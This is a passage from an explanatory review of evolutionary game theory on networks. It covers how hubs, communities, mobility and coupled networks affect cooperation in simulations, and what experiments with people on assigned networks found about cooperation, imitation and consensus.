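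The second test measures how the absorption time grows with n, using populations small enough for every run to finish. w must stay fixed as n grows, because setting w = 1/n would hide exponential growth. If coexistence is metastable, the logarithm of the mean absorption time grows linearly with n once wn is large, so doubling the population roughly squares the time. If fixation is merely slow, the time grows as a power of n. For example, on a random graph with equal degrees and no selection, doubling the population doubles the number of generations.

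On a scale-free network with ν below 4, the logarithm of the time plotted against n bends downwards even when coexistence is metastable. Plotting it instead against the power of n from Assaf and Mobilia's formula, such as n^0.8 for ν = 3.5, gives a straight line.

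## Graphs with hubs and communities

Real social networks usually have hubs, who have many times the average number of neighbours, and communities, whose members mostly know one another. G(n,p) has neither, because it gives every pair of players the same chance of an edge. Whether hubs help cooperation depends on how players count their payoffs and how strongly payoffs affect copying.

### Cooperation on scale-free graphs

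Scale-free graphs have a few hubs with very many neighbours. Most simulations build these graphs with the Barabási–Albert model, in which players arrive one at a time and each links to a fixed number of earlier players. The probability of linking to an earlier player is proportional to the number of neighbours that player already has. The oldest players become hubs and are often neighbours of one another.

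Santos and Pacheco simulated two games on scale-free graphs in 2005. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, repeated the simulations with the same numbers of players and rounds (10,000 each) and a mean degree of 4. Players summed their payoffs and all updated at once by proportional imitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned T against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. For every T between 1 and 2, cooperation was much more common on the scale-free graphs than on regular lattices or random graphs.

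*Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) extended the comparison to more payoffs and to the stag hunt. It kept the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and varied the other two payoffs.

| Graph | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift (hawk-dove) | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Cooperators die out | Both strategies coexist | Cooperators die out if a lone cooperator loses too much |
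| Random, degrees close to the mean | Cooperators survive for some payoffs | Defectors prevail only at high T | Cooperators withstand larger losses |
| Scale-free, random links | Coexistence over a wider range | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators withstand still larger losses |
| Barabási–Albert | Cooperators withstand larger losses | Defectors die out | Defectors die out where they had coexisted |

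The last two graphs had the same degrees, so the difference comes from the links among hubs in the Barabási–Albert model. The results held for populations of 100 to 100,000. If we add 1 to every payoff so that two hawks earn 0, our hawk-dove game lies at the edge of the snowdrift range. Based on these results, doves would take over a Barabási–Albert graph, although they make up only a third of a well-mixed population.

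### How a cooperating hub spreads its strategy

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 24 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 12. A defector with four neighbours, two of them cooperators, earns 3. If the defector compares itself with the hub, it copies the hub with probability (12 − 3)/(24 × 1.5), or 25 per cent. The hub never copies the defector, because the defector earns less. A defector would need at least nine cooperating neighbours to out-earn the hub, so only another hub could convert it. As more of the hub's neighbours copy it, its payoff rises towards 24, and a defector needs even more cooperating neighbours to out-earn it.

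A defecting hub does even better at first, earning 18 from the same neighbours. But as they copy it, it has fewer cooperators to exploit. Once only one neighbour still cooperates, the hub earns 1.5. If that neighbour's other three neighbours cooperate, the neighbour earns 3, so the hub may copy it and become a cooperator. Masuda describes the same asymmetry in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, where hubs hold on to cooperation but not to defection.

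Hubs also make the outcome depend more on the starting state. According to *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012), a prisoner's dilemma between neighbours leads to coexistence across the population when degrees are equal. When degrees are very unequal, the population behaves as if it were playing a coordination game, so cooperation spreads only if there are enough cooperators at the start.

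Other changes to the model weaken the advantage of hubs. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that results on Barabási–Albert graphs depend strongly on how players update. When Tomassini and colleagues had all players update at once by imitating the best, with T = 1.8, cooperation collapsed and never recovered in about a fifth of runs. If the largest hub defects while its neighbours cooperate, they all copy it in the next round. Cooperation was higher and steadier when players updated one at a time, because the hub's payoff had time to fall before everyone had copied it.

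The same simulations tested whether established cooperation survives a shock. Switching a few random players to defection had no lasting effect. After one to five cooperating hubs switched to defection, cooperation failed to recover in about a sixth of prisoner's dilemma runs and a third of snowdrift runs under proportional imitation.

### What an extra neighbour is worth

The hub in the example has a higher total payoff than its neighbours only because it plays more games. It averages 0.5 per game, while the defector averages 0.75. When Tomassini and colleagues averaged payoffs instead of summing them, cooperation on scale-free graphs fell to about its level on regular and random graphs. They also tried intermediate cases by dividing each player's total by a power of its degree. As the power rose from 0 (summing) to 1 (averaging), cooperation declined steadily at every T.

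Masuda kept summed payoffs but subtracted h per neighbour from each player's payoff in every round. In the example, the hub then earns 12 − 24h and the defector 3 − 4h, so the hub earns less than the defector when h exceeds 0.45. Masuda simulated the game on Barabási–Albert graphs and, for comparison, on random graphs where everyone had eight neighbours. Each graph had 5,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start.

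| Cost per neighbour h | Values of T at which the scale-free graph had more cooperators |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | The wide range found without a cost |
| 0.3 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 | None |

On the graphs with equal degrees, the cost made no difference. At a cost of 2 or more, the scale-free graphs again seemed to have more cooperators, but only because Masuda measured cooperation after 5,000 generations, before the simulation had finished. Players with few neighbours lost least, so they rarely copied anyone, and some kept their starting strategies for more than 300,000 generations.

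A cost per neighbour is equivalent to subtracting a constant from all four payoffs. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, calculated the effect of such a shift on proportional imitation. If every payoff rises by β, the chance that player i copies a better-paid neighbour j changes by

β · (k_j − k_i) / (D · max(k_i, k_j))

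where k_i and k_j are the two degrees and D is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. In the simulations by Tomassini and colleagues, subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation, which agrees with Masuda's result for h = 1. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others.

Luthi and colleagues propose counting only what a player earns in each game above the minimum it could have guaranteed itself. This minimum is 1 in our stag hunt (from hunting hare) and 0 in the hawk-dove game (from playing dove). Adding a constant to every payoff raises the minimum by the same amount, so the amount counted does not change. Hubs can still earn more than others, and a fair amount of cooperation survived in simulations of all three games. But the scheme does not resolve Masuda's objection, because it also cancels any payoff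 deduction for keeping a neighbour. Whether hubs promote cooperation in this model depends on whether an additional relationship normally leaves a player better off.

Hubs may also matter less on networks where a player's neighbours tend to be linked to one another. In *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, Kleineberg (2017) found that groups of nearby cooperators can sustain cooperation better than hubs do on such networks, and that unequal degrees can even hinder cooperation.

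### Hubs under weak selection

Under death-birth updating and weak selection, hubs tend to raise the benefit that cooperation needs. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, used pair approximation with summed payoffs, so a cooperator pays c for each neighbour. If the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. The right-hand side is the mean degree of a neighbour. It exceeds the mean degree of a player because a player with many neighbours appears on many other players' lists.

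On G(n,p), the mean squared degree is d² + d, so a neighbour has d + 1 neighbours on average. Hubs raise this average. Suppose 90 per cent of players have four neighbours and 10 per cent have 24. The mean degree is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 and the mean squared degree is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 576 = 72, so a neighbour has 72/6 = 12 neighbours on average. On a Barabási–Albert graph of 10,000 players with a mean degree of 4, a neighbour has roughly 13 neighbours on average, and this number grows with log n. Konno concludes that cooperation cannot succeed on very large scale-free graphs.

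This estimate probably exaggerates the effect of hubs, because it gives every neighbour the same average degree. The random-walk method behind the exact critical ratio suggests a smaller effect. The ratio depends mainly on how likely two walkers at the ends of an edge are to meet on the next move. Each steps onto the other with probability 1/k, where k is the degree of its own vertex. At a random end of a random edge, this probability averages 1/⟨k⟩, or 1/6 in the example. Summing payoffs gives hubs extra weight at one end of the edge, where the average falls to ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, or 1/12. The mean of 1/6 and 1/12 is 1/8, so the benefit must be about eight times the cost. With averaged payoffs, both ends contribute 1/6, so the benefit must be about six times the cost.

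| Large graph with mean degree 6 | Averaged payoffs | Summed payoffs, random walks | Summed payoffs, Konno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 6 neighbours | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| G(n,p) | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 90% have 4, 10% have 24 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The averaged column agrees with the formula of Fotouhi and colleagues, which approaches the mean degree in large populations. The random-walk estimate puts the summed requirement below twice the mean degree, so hubs would make cooperation harder but not impossible.

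Allen and colleagues studied 1.3 million random graphs, using averaged payoffs. On many of these graphs, the mean degree of a neighbour was a reasonable guide to the critical ratio, but the ratio still varied widely. Some graphs with very large hubs strongly favour cooperation. A single star cannot support cooperation, but joining the hubs of two large stars gives a critical ratio of 5/2. Joining the hubs of many large stars to one another lowers the ratio to 3/2, below the mean degree of 2. A leaf can copy only its hub, so each star soon settles on one strategy. A cooperating hub is then surrounded by cooperating leaves when it competes with other hubs.

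### Why hubs help in one model and hinder in the other

The simulations and the weak-selection results concern different questions and different processes, so they do not conflict. In the donation game with b = 10, c = 1 and summed payoffs, the 24-neighbour hub earns 12 × 10 − 24 = 96 if it cooperates and half of its neighbours do too, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 20. Under proportional imitation, the defector may copy the hub, but not vice versa.

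Under death-birth updating with w = 0.001, the hub's fitness is 1.095 and the defector's is 1.019, so the hub has only a slight advantage in filling a vacancy. The hub also dies as often as any other node. When it does, a neighbour chosen almost at random replaces it, and half of its neighbours are defectors. So the hub's high payoff does not preserve its strategy long enough for a lasting group of cooperators to form around it.

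The weak-selection results also start from a single cooperator, whereas Masuda's simulations start with half of the players cooperating. A hub that cooperates alone earns −24, while a lone cooperator with four neighbours earns −4. The hub needs four cooperating neighbours to earn more than a defector who earns only from the hub. In Masuda's simulations, most hubs have at least that many from the start.

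### Communities

The stochastic block model divides the players into m groups of about equal size. Two players in the same group are connected with probability p, and two in different groups with a lower probability q. If q were equal to p, the model would be G(n,p). Fotouhi and colleagues approximated the critical ratio for this model under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs. With three groups, p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, their approximation's error was below 1 per cent for populations as small as 40.

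The next table applies their formulas to 100 players with p = 0.8.

| Between-group probability q | Two groups of 50 | Four groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 200 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 60 |
| 0.2 | practically none | 110 |
| 0.3 | none | 280 |
| 0.4 | none | practically none |

None of these groups could support cooperation alone, because each player has edges to more than half of its group. A few links between groups make cooperation possible. Inside a mixed group, defectors still have the advantage. But where a group of cooperators borders a group of defectors, the cooperators earn more, because nearly all their neighbours cooperate, and their strategy can spread across the border. Adding more links between groups weakens this effect. For large n, cooperation becomes impossible when q exceeds

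(m − 2p) / [2(m − 1)]

which is where the average player has edges to half of the whole population. The within-group probability has a similar effect. With four groups of 25 and very few links between them, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the critical ratio from 33 to about 9. A single group of 25 with p = 0.3 would need a ratio of about 18.

In this approximation, the division into groups affects the critical ratio almost entirely through the mean degree, so a G(n,p) graph with the same number of players and edges has nearly the same critical ratio. Very weak links between groups make takeover extremely slow, because a strategy must spread from group to group, and the critical ratio does not reflect this delay.

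### Players who move

If players can move around the graph, having few neighbours no longer helps cooperation. In *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks*, Erovenko and Broom (2023) gave each of 50 players a home vertex. In each of ten rounds, players stayed or moved to a neighbouring vertex, losing some payoff if they moved, and then played a public goods game with whoever was there. A cooperator gave up 0.04 of its payoff to provide 0.4, which the others at the vertex shared. After the ten rounds, players returned home to reproduce.

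Players tended to stay with cooperators and leave defectors. A player who stayed half the time when alone would stay with a single cooperator 97 per cent of the time and with a single defector 3 per cent. In earlier work with this model, cooperation did best on the complete graph and worst on the star. In the donation game on a fixed graph, by contrast, a complete graph rules out cooperation.

Erovenko and Broom compared G(n,p), Barabási–Albert graphs, random graphs with equal degrees, and rings with some edges rewired at random. The type of graph affected the outcome only when the mean degree was low. Each type gave the same results as the complete graph above a certain mean degree, which varied by type but was far below that of the complete graph. The study used one population size and one set of game payoffs, partly because the simulations and analysis took about six months.

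### Two coupled networks

People also belong to several networks at once, such as work and friendship. *Evolution of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2020) studies players who take part in a separate donation game in each network. A player can cooperate in one and defect in another, but its total payoff affects how often others copy it in both. The paper shows that coupling networks in this way can favour cooperation in all of them, even when none would favour it alone.

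In *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, Bhaumik and Masuda (2026) replaced one of the two games with a contest between opinions. The new opinion has a payoff of r and the old one has a payoff of 1, regardless of the neighbours' opinions. On a ring of ten players, cooperation normally needs a benefit of 8/3 (2.67) times the cost. Coupling the ring to a second one with r = 2 lowers this threshold to 2.57, and r = 10.78 lowers it to 1.74, about the same effect as coupling to a second donation game with b/c = 10.

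Coupling can also make cooperation harder, depending on the networks, where the first cooperator and the new opinion start, and whether the opinion has an advantage (r > 1) or a disadvantage (r < 1). Bhaumik and Masuda examined all 2,763,739 distinct combinations of two six-player networks and starting positions. Selection could favour cooperation in 17 per cent of them. Among those, an r slightly above 1 lowers the critical ratio in 37 per cent of cases and raises it in 63 per cent. An r slightly below 1 has the opposite effect in each case.

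For pairs of G(n,p) graphs with 15 players, coupling had more effect when the game network was dense and the opinion network sparse. With p = 0.4 in the game network, raising r by 1 typically moved the critical ratio by at least 0.16. The ratio is about 27 under the G(n,p) approximation, so a shift of 0.16 is less than 1 per cent. In simulations, the predicted ratios were accurate at a selection strength of 0.02 but substantially wrong at 0.2, although coupling still helped cooperation at 0.2 with a suitable r.

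## What experiments with people on assigned networks found

The predictions so far depend on update rules that modellers chose. Experiments can test the predictions and the rules together by placing people on a network, paying them according to the game's payoffs and recording their choices. In most of these experiments, people play a prisoner's dilemma and make one choice per round, which applies to all their neighbours. To isolate the effect of the network, researchers compare people who keep the same neighbours with people who get new ones every round.

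### Cooperation on lattices and hubs

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students into groups of 16. Each group occupied a 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. Neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. No stable clusters of cooperators formed, and cooperation declined from about 70 per cent under both arrangements, with no significant difference between them.

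A lattice of 16 leaves little room for clusters, so Grujić, Fosco and colleagues put 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010). Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and every other outcome paid nothing. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with changing neighbours and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50 per cent in the first part and at 32 per cent in the last, but it ended near 20 per cent whether or not neighbours were fixed. Simulated players on the same lattice who imitated their most successful neighbour ended with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation.

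Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues used the same payoffs, in an experimental currency, with 1,229 high-school students in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). Of these students, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Over 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, cooperation fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent on both networks, and the two curves nearly coincided. Participants with many neighbours did not clearly differ from the others in how often they cooperated, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

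This result does not fully test whether hubs spread cooperation, because that mechanism depends on players comparing total payoffs. The screen showed payoffs per neighbour to hide how many neighbours each person had, so nobody could see a hub's higher total.

### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had used payoffs too low to satisfy the rule b/c > k. They ran a donation game on rings, with each person linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. After every round, participants saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

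In a laboratory experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperation was six times the cost. Cooperation held steady when neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed. In an online experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Rand and colleagues set both the number of neighbours (k) and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) to 2, 4 or 6, giving nine combinations. In the pooled data from the three combinations with b/c above k, cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game and cooperators clustered. In the other six, cooperation kept falling. Changing the neighbours each round made cooperation decline even when b/c exceeded k.

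Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the rule with 144 people playing 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Mutual cooperation paid 5, mutual defection paid 1, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 6 while the cooperator earned 0. This is a donation game with b/c = 5, so they expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. Cooperation instead fell from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent, and they concluded that the rule may need revision.

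However, b/c > k is the condition for a large population. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact weak-selection threshold given earlier is 7, so a ratio of 5 was too low. The same ratio would just suffice on a 6 × 6 lattice.

For payoffs that do not form a donation game, we can make the same comparison by replacing b/c with (X + Y)/(X − Y). Here X = u(D,C) − u(C,D) and Y = u(C,C) − u(D,D), where C is cooperate and D is defect. If u(C,C) = 7, u(D,C) = 10 and the other two payoffs are 0, the ratio is 17/3, or about 5.7.

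| Experiment with fixed neighbours | People per network | Neighbours | Payoff ratio | Ratio needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| Grujić, Fosco and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Stable |
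| Rand and colleagues, online, b/c > k | About 24 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 or 5.5 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online, b/c ≤ k | About 24 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2.2, 5.5 or 11 | Declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to 30–40% |

The exact threshold agrees with every result in the table except that of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Their other network probably met the condition too, since it needed a payoff ratio of roughly 3 to 5. Cassar's 2007 experiment on local, random and small-world networks (mostly local links plus a few long ones) also agrees with the threshold, because people had four neighbours, the payoff ratio was only 4, and cooperation was hard to reach.

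### Why the largest experiment disagrees

Cooperation declined in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment and lasted in Rand and colleagues', but both experiments met the condition, so the payoff ratio cannot explain the difference. What participants could see does not explain it either, because both groups saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, and showing payoffs per neighbour does not change their ranking on a lattice. Visibility better explains some older failures, including Cassar's, where participants could not see what their neighbours earned and so could not copy the successful ones.

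Rand and colleagues note that the larger experiment used each network only once, so it gives two independent observations however many people took part. They also suggest that high-school students may have explored more. Exploration breaks up clusters, because someone surrounded by cooperators may suddenly defect. In their own data, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated defected in the next round 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1 per cent otherwise. By their calculation, a rate of 5.1 per cent raises the b/c ratio needed for cooperation with four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. A moderately higher rate could raise it above 5.7.

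This explanation is plausible but unproven. People may explore less partly because cooperation is already working. Rand and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they ran only four sessions for each online combination. Repeating the larger experiment on several networks, with a payoff ratio well above 6, would be a more decisive test.

### The update rule people seem to use

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response to the neighbours' last choices, but few participants defected in every round. On the 13 × 13 lattice, 33 of 169 always defected in the final part, and in the groups of 16 with fixed neighbours, 5 of 240 did.

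Imitation is harder to rule out. In the first rounds of Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 62 per cent of choices matched the rule "imitate the best". But the best-paid neighbour was usually a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be imitating. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues checked for this by randomly moving the recorded sequences of choices to other places on the lattice. Apparent imitation was about as common as before, so chance could account for it. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), Grujić, Röhl and colleagues applied the same test to the groups of 16 and found slightly more imitation than chance would produce.

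Defectors whose neighbours all defect depart most clearly from both rules. They have no cooperator to copy and would earn less by cooperating, yet in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment they switched to cooperation in 25 per cent of 1,400 cases. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, but there were only 45 such cases.

Traulsen and colleagues fitted a rule in which players either imitate the best or choose at random. The share of choices in round t that imitation could not explain was about

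0.38 × 0.962^(t − 1)

The share of choices that did not match imitation fell from 38 per cent in the first round to 15 per cent in the twenty-fifth. A random choice between two strategies matches imitation half the time, so the implied share of random choices is double that, falling from 76 to 30 per cent. Simulations that combined imitation with random choice reproduced the decline in cooperation, and keeping neighbours fixed made almost no difference.

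They also fitted a Fermi function to comparisons with the best-paid neighbour using the other strategy. The fitted noise level K was about €0.83, so a neighbour who earned €0.50 more had about a 65 per cent chance of being copied. Payoffs therefore influenced choices too strongly for weak-selection formulas to be reliable.

Much of what looks random may be a response to what neighbours did. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues found a pattern they call moody conditional cooperation. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and sometimes less likely. The 1,229 students showed the same pattern, and differences in payoff per neighbour did not predict their next choices.

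Grujić and Lenaerts provide the best evidence that payoffs still matter. They showed neighbours' earnings to 80 participants and hid them from the other 64. Participants were more likely to switch when they could see that a neighbour who had made the other choice earned much more. This mostly encouraged defection, since defectors usually earned more. A realistic rule would therefore combine conditional cooperation, payoff comparison and frequent exploration.

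When people follow such rules, the network has little effect on cooperation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues fitted three rules to the data from the groups of 16 and simulated them on larger lattices. In these simulations, a fixed lattice raised cooperation only when players imitated the best without exploring. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, interpret the original result more narrowly, as showing that exploration prevents cooperation over the time that experiments can cover. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) puts a measured moody rule into a network model and finds more cooperation on denser networks, the opposite of what b/c > k implies.

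### Reaching agreement

Network structure has had clearer effects on coordination. *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) describes 81 experiments in which 36 people were paid only if they all agreed on one of two choices. Some were paid more if the group settled on the first choice, and others if it settled on the second. A minority could get everyone to settle on the choice it preferred if its members were well connected.

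*Behavioral Dynamics and Influence in Networked Coloring and Consensus* (Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, 2010) compared this kind of consensus task with colouring, where people must choose a different colour from each neighbour. Adding long-distance links made consensus easier and colouring harder. This loosely matches the theory for best response on dense random graphs, where players can become unanimous whether they copy the majority or the minority. Unanimity solves a consensus task but leaves every pair of neighbours in conflict in a colouring task.

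Position also matters when preferences conflict. Giese, Gaisbauer and colleagues (2023) studied groups of seven people in *The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks*. In 156 networks, two people had incentives to favour opposite options, and the one with more neighbours was more likely to prevail. In another 72, only one person had an incentive to favour a particular option, and that person's position made no significant difference.

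In a voting game in *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* (2026), each participant saw a random, slightly altered sample of the previous round's votes, much as if the network were redrawn every round. Participants could also abstain, an intermediate state that a two-strategy model lacks. Groups moved from one consensus to the other through periods when many participants abstained.

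These tasks differ from the stag hunt on a graph because they reward agreement across the whole group or with its majority, not a match with each neighbour. They do not test whether a better convention can spread from a few players.

### What small groups can test

An experiment on a network of 36 people is too small to distinguish between theorems about large populations, because the mean degrees at which they apply are too close together. Ignoring constants, a random graph becomes connected at a mean degree of log n, which is 3.6 for 36 people. Two of the proven density bounds for unanimity without a payoff bias are n^(1/3) and √n, which are 3.3 and 6. Adding three neighbours per person would cross all three values. Even with 625 people, they are only 6.4, 8.5 and 25.

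Players in small networks are also close together. On the 4 × 4 lattice, 11 of the 16 places are within two steps of any player, counting the player's own. Small random graphs can also leave some players unconnected to the rest. *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) describes seven-round games in which six people start with five random links and can pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. Five links placed at random connect all six people only 43 per cent of the time.

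A theorem that holds with high probability applies to many graphs, so the number of networks matters more in a test of it than the number of participants. If four sessions out of four succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 47 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The cooperation experiments also do not measure fixation probabilities, because they start with many cooperators instead of one, and people keep reintroducing strategies that their neighbours have abandoned.

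Small groups are better suited to measuring how individuals respond to their neighbours, and modellers can use those measurements in simulations of any size. For example, Kreindler and Young's upper limit on how long a better convention takes to spread applies when people surrounded by the old convention try the new one at least 5 per cent of the time. In experiments by Rand and colleagues and by Traulsen and colleagues, defectors surrounded by defectors tried cooperation 16 to 25 per cent of the time. If people experiment as often in a stag hunt, results for frequent errors will describe their behaviour better than results for error rates approaching zero.
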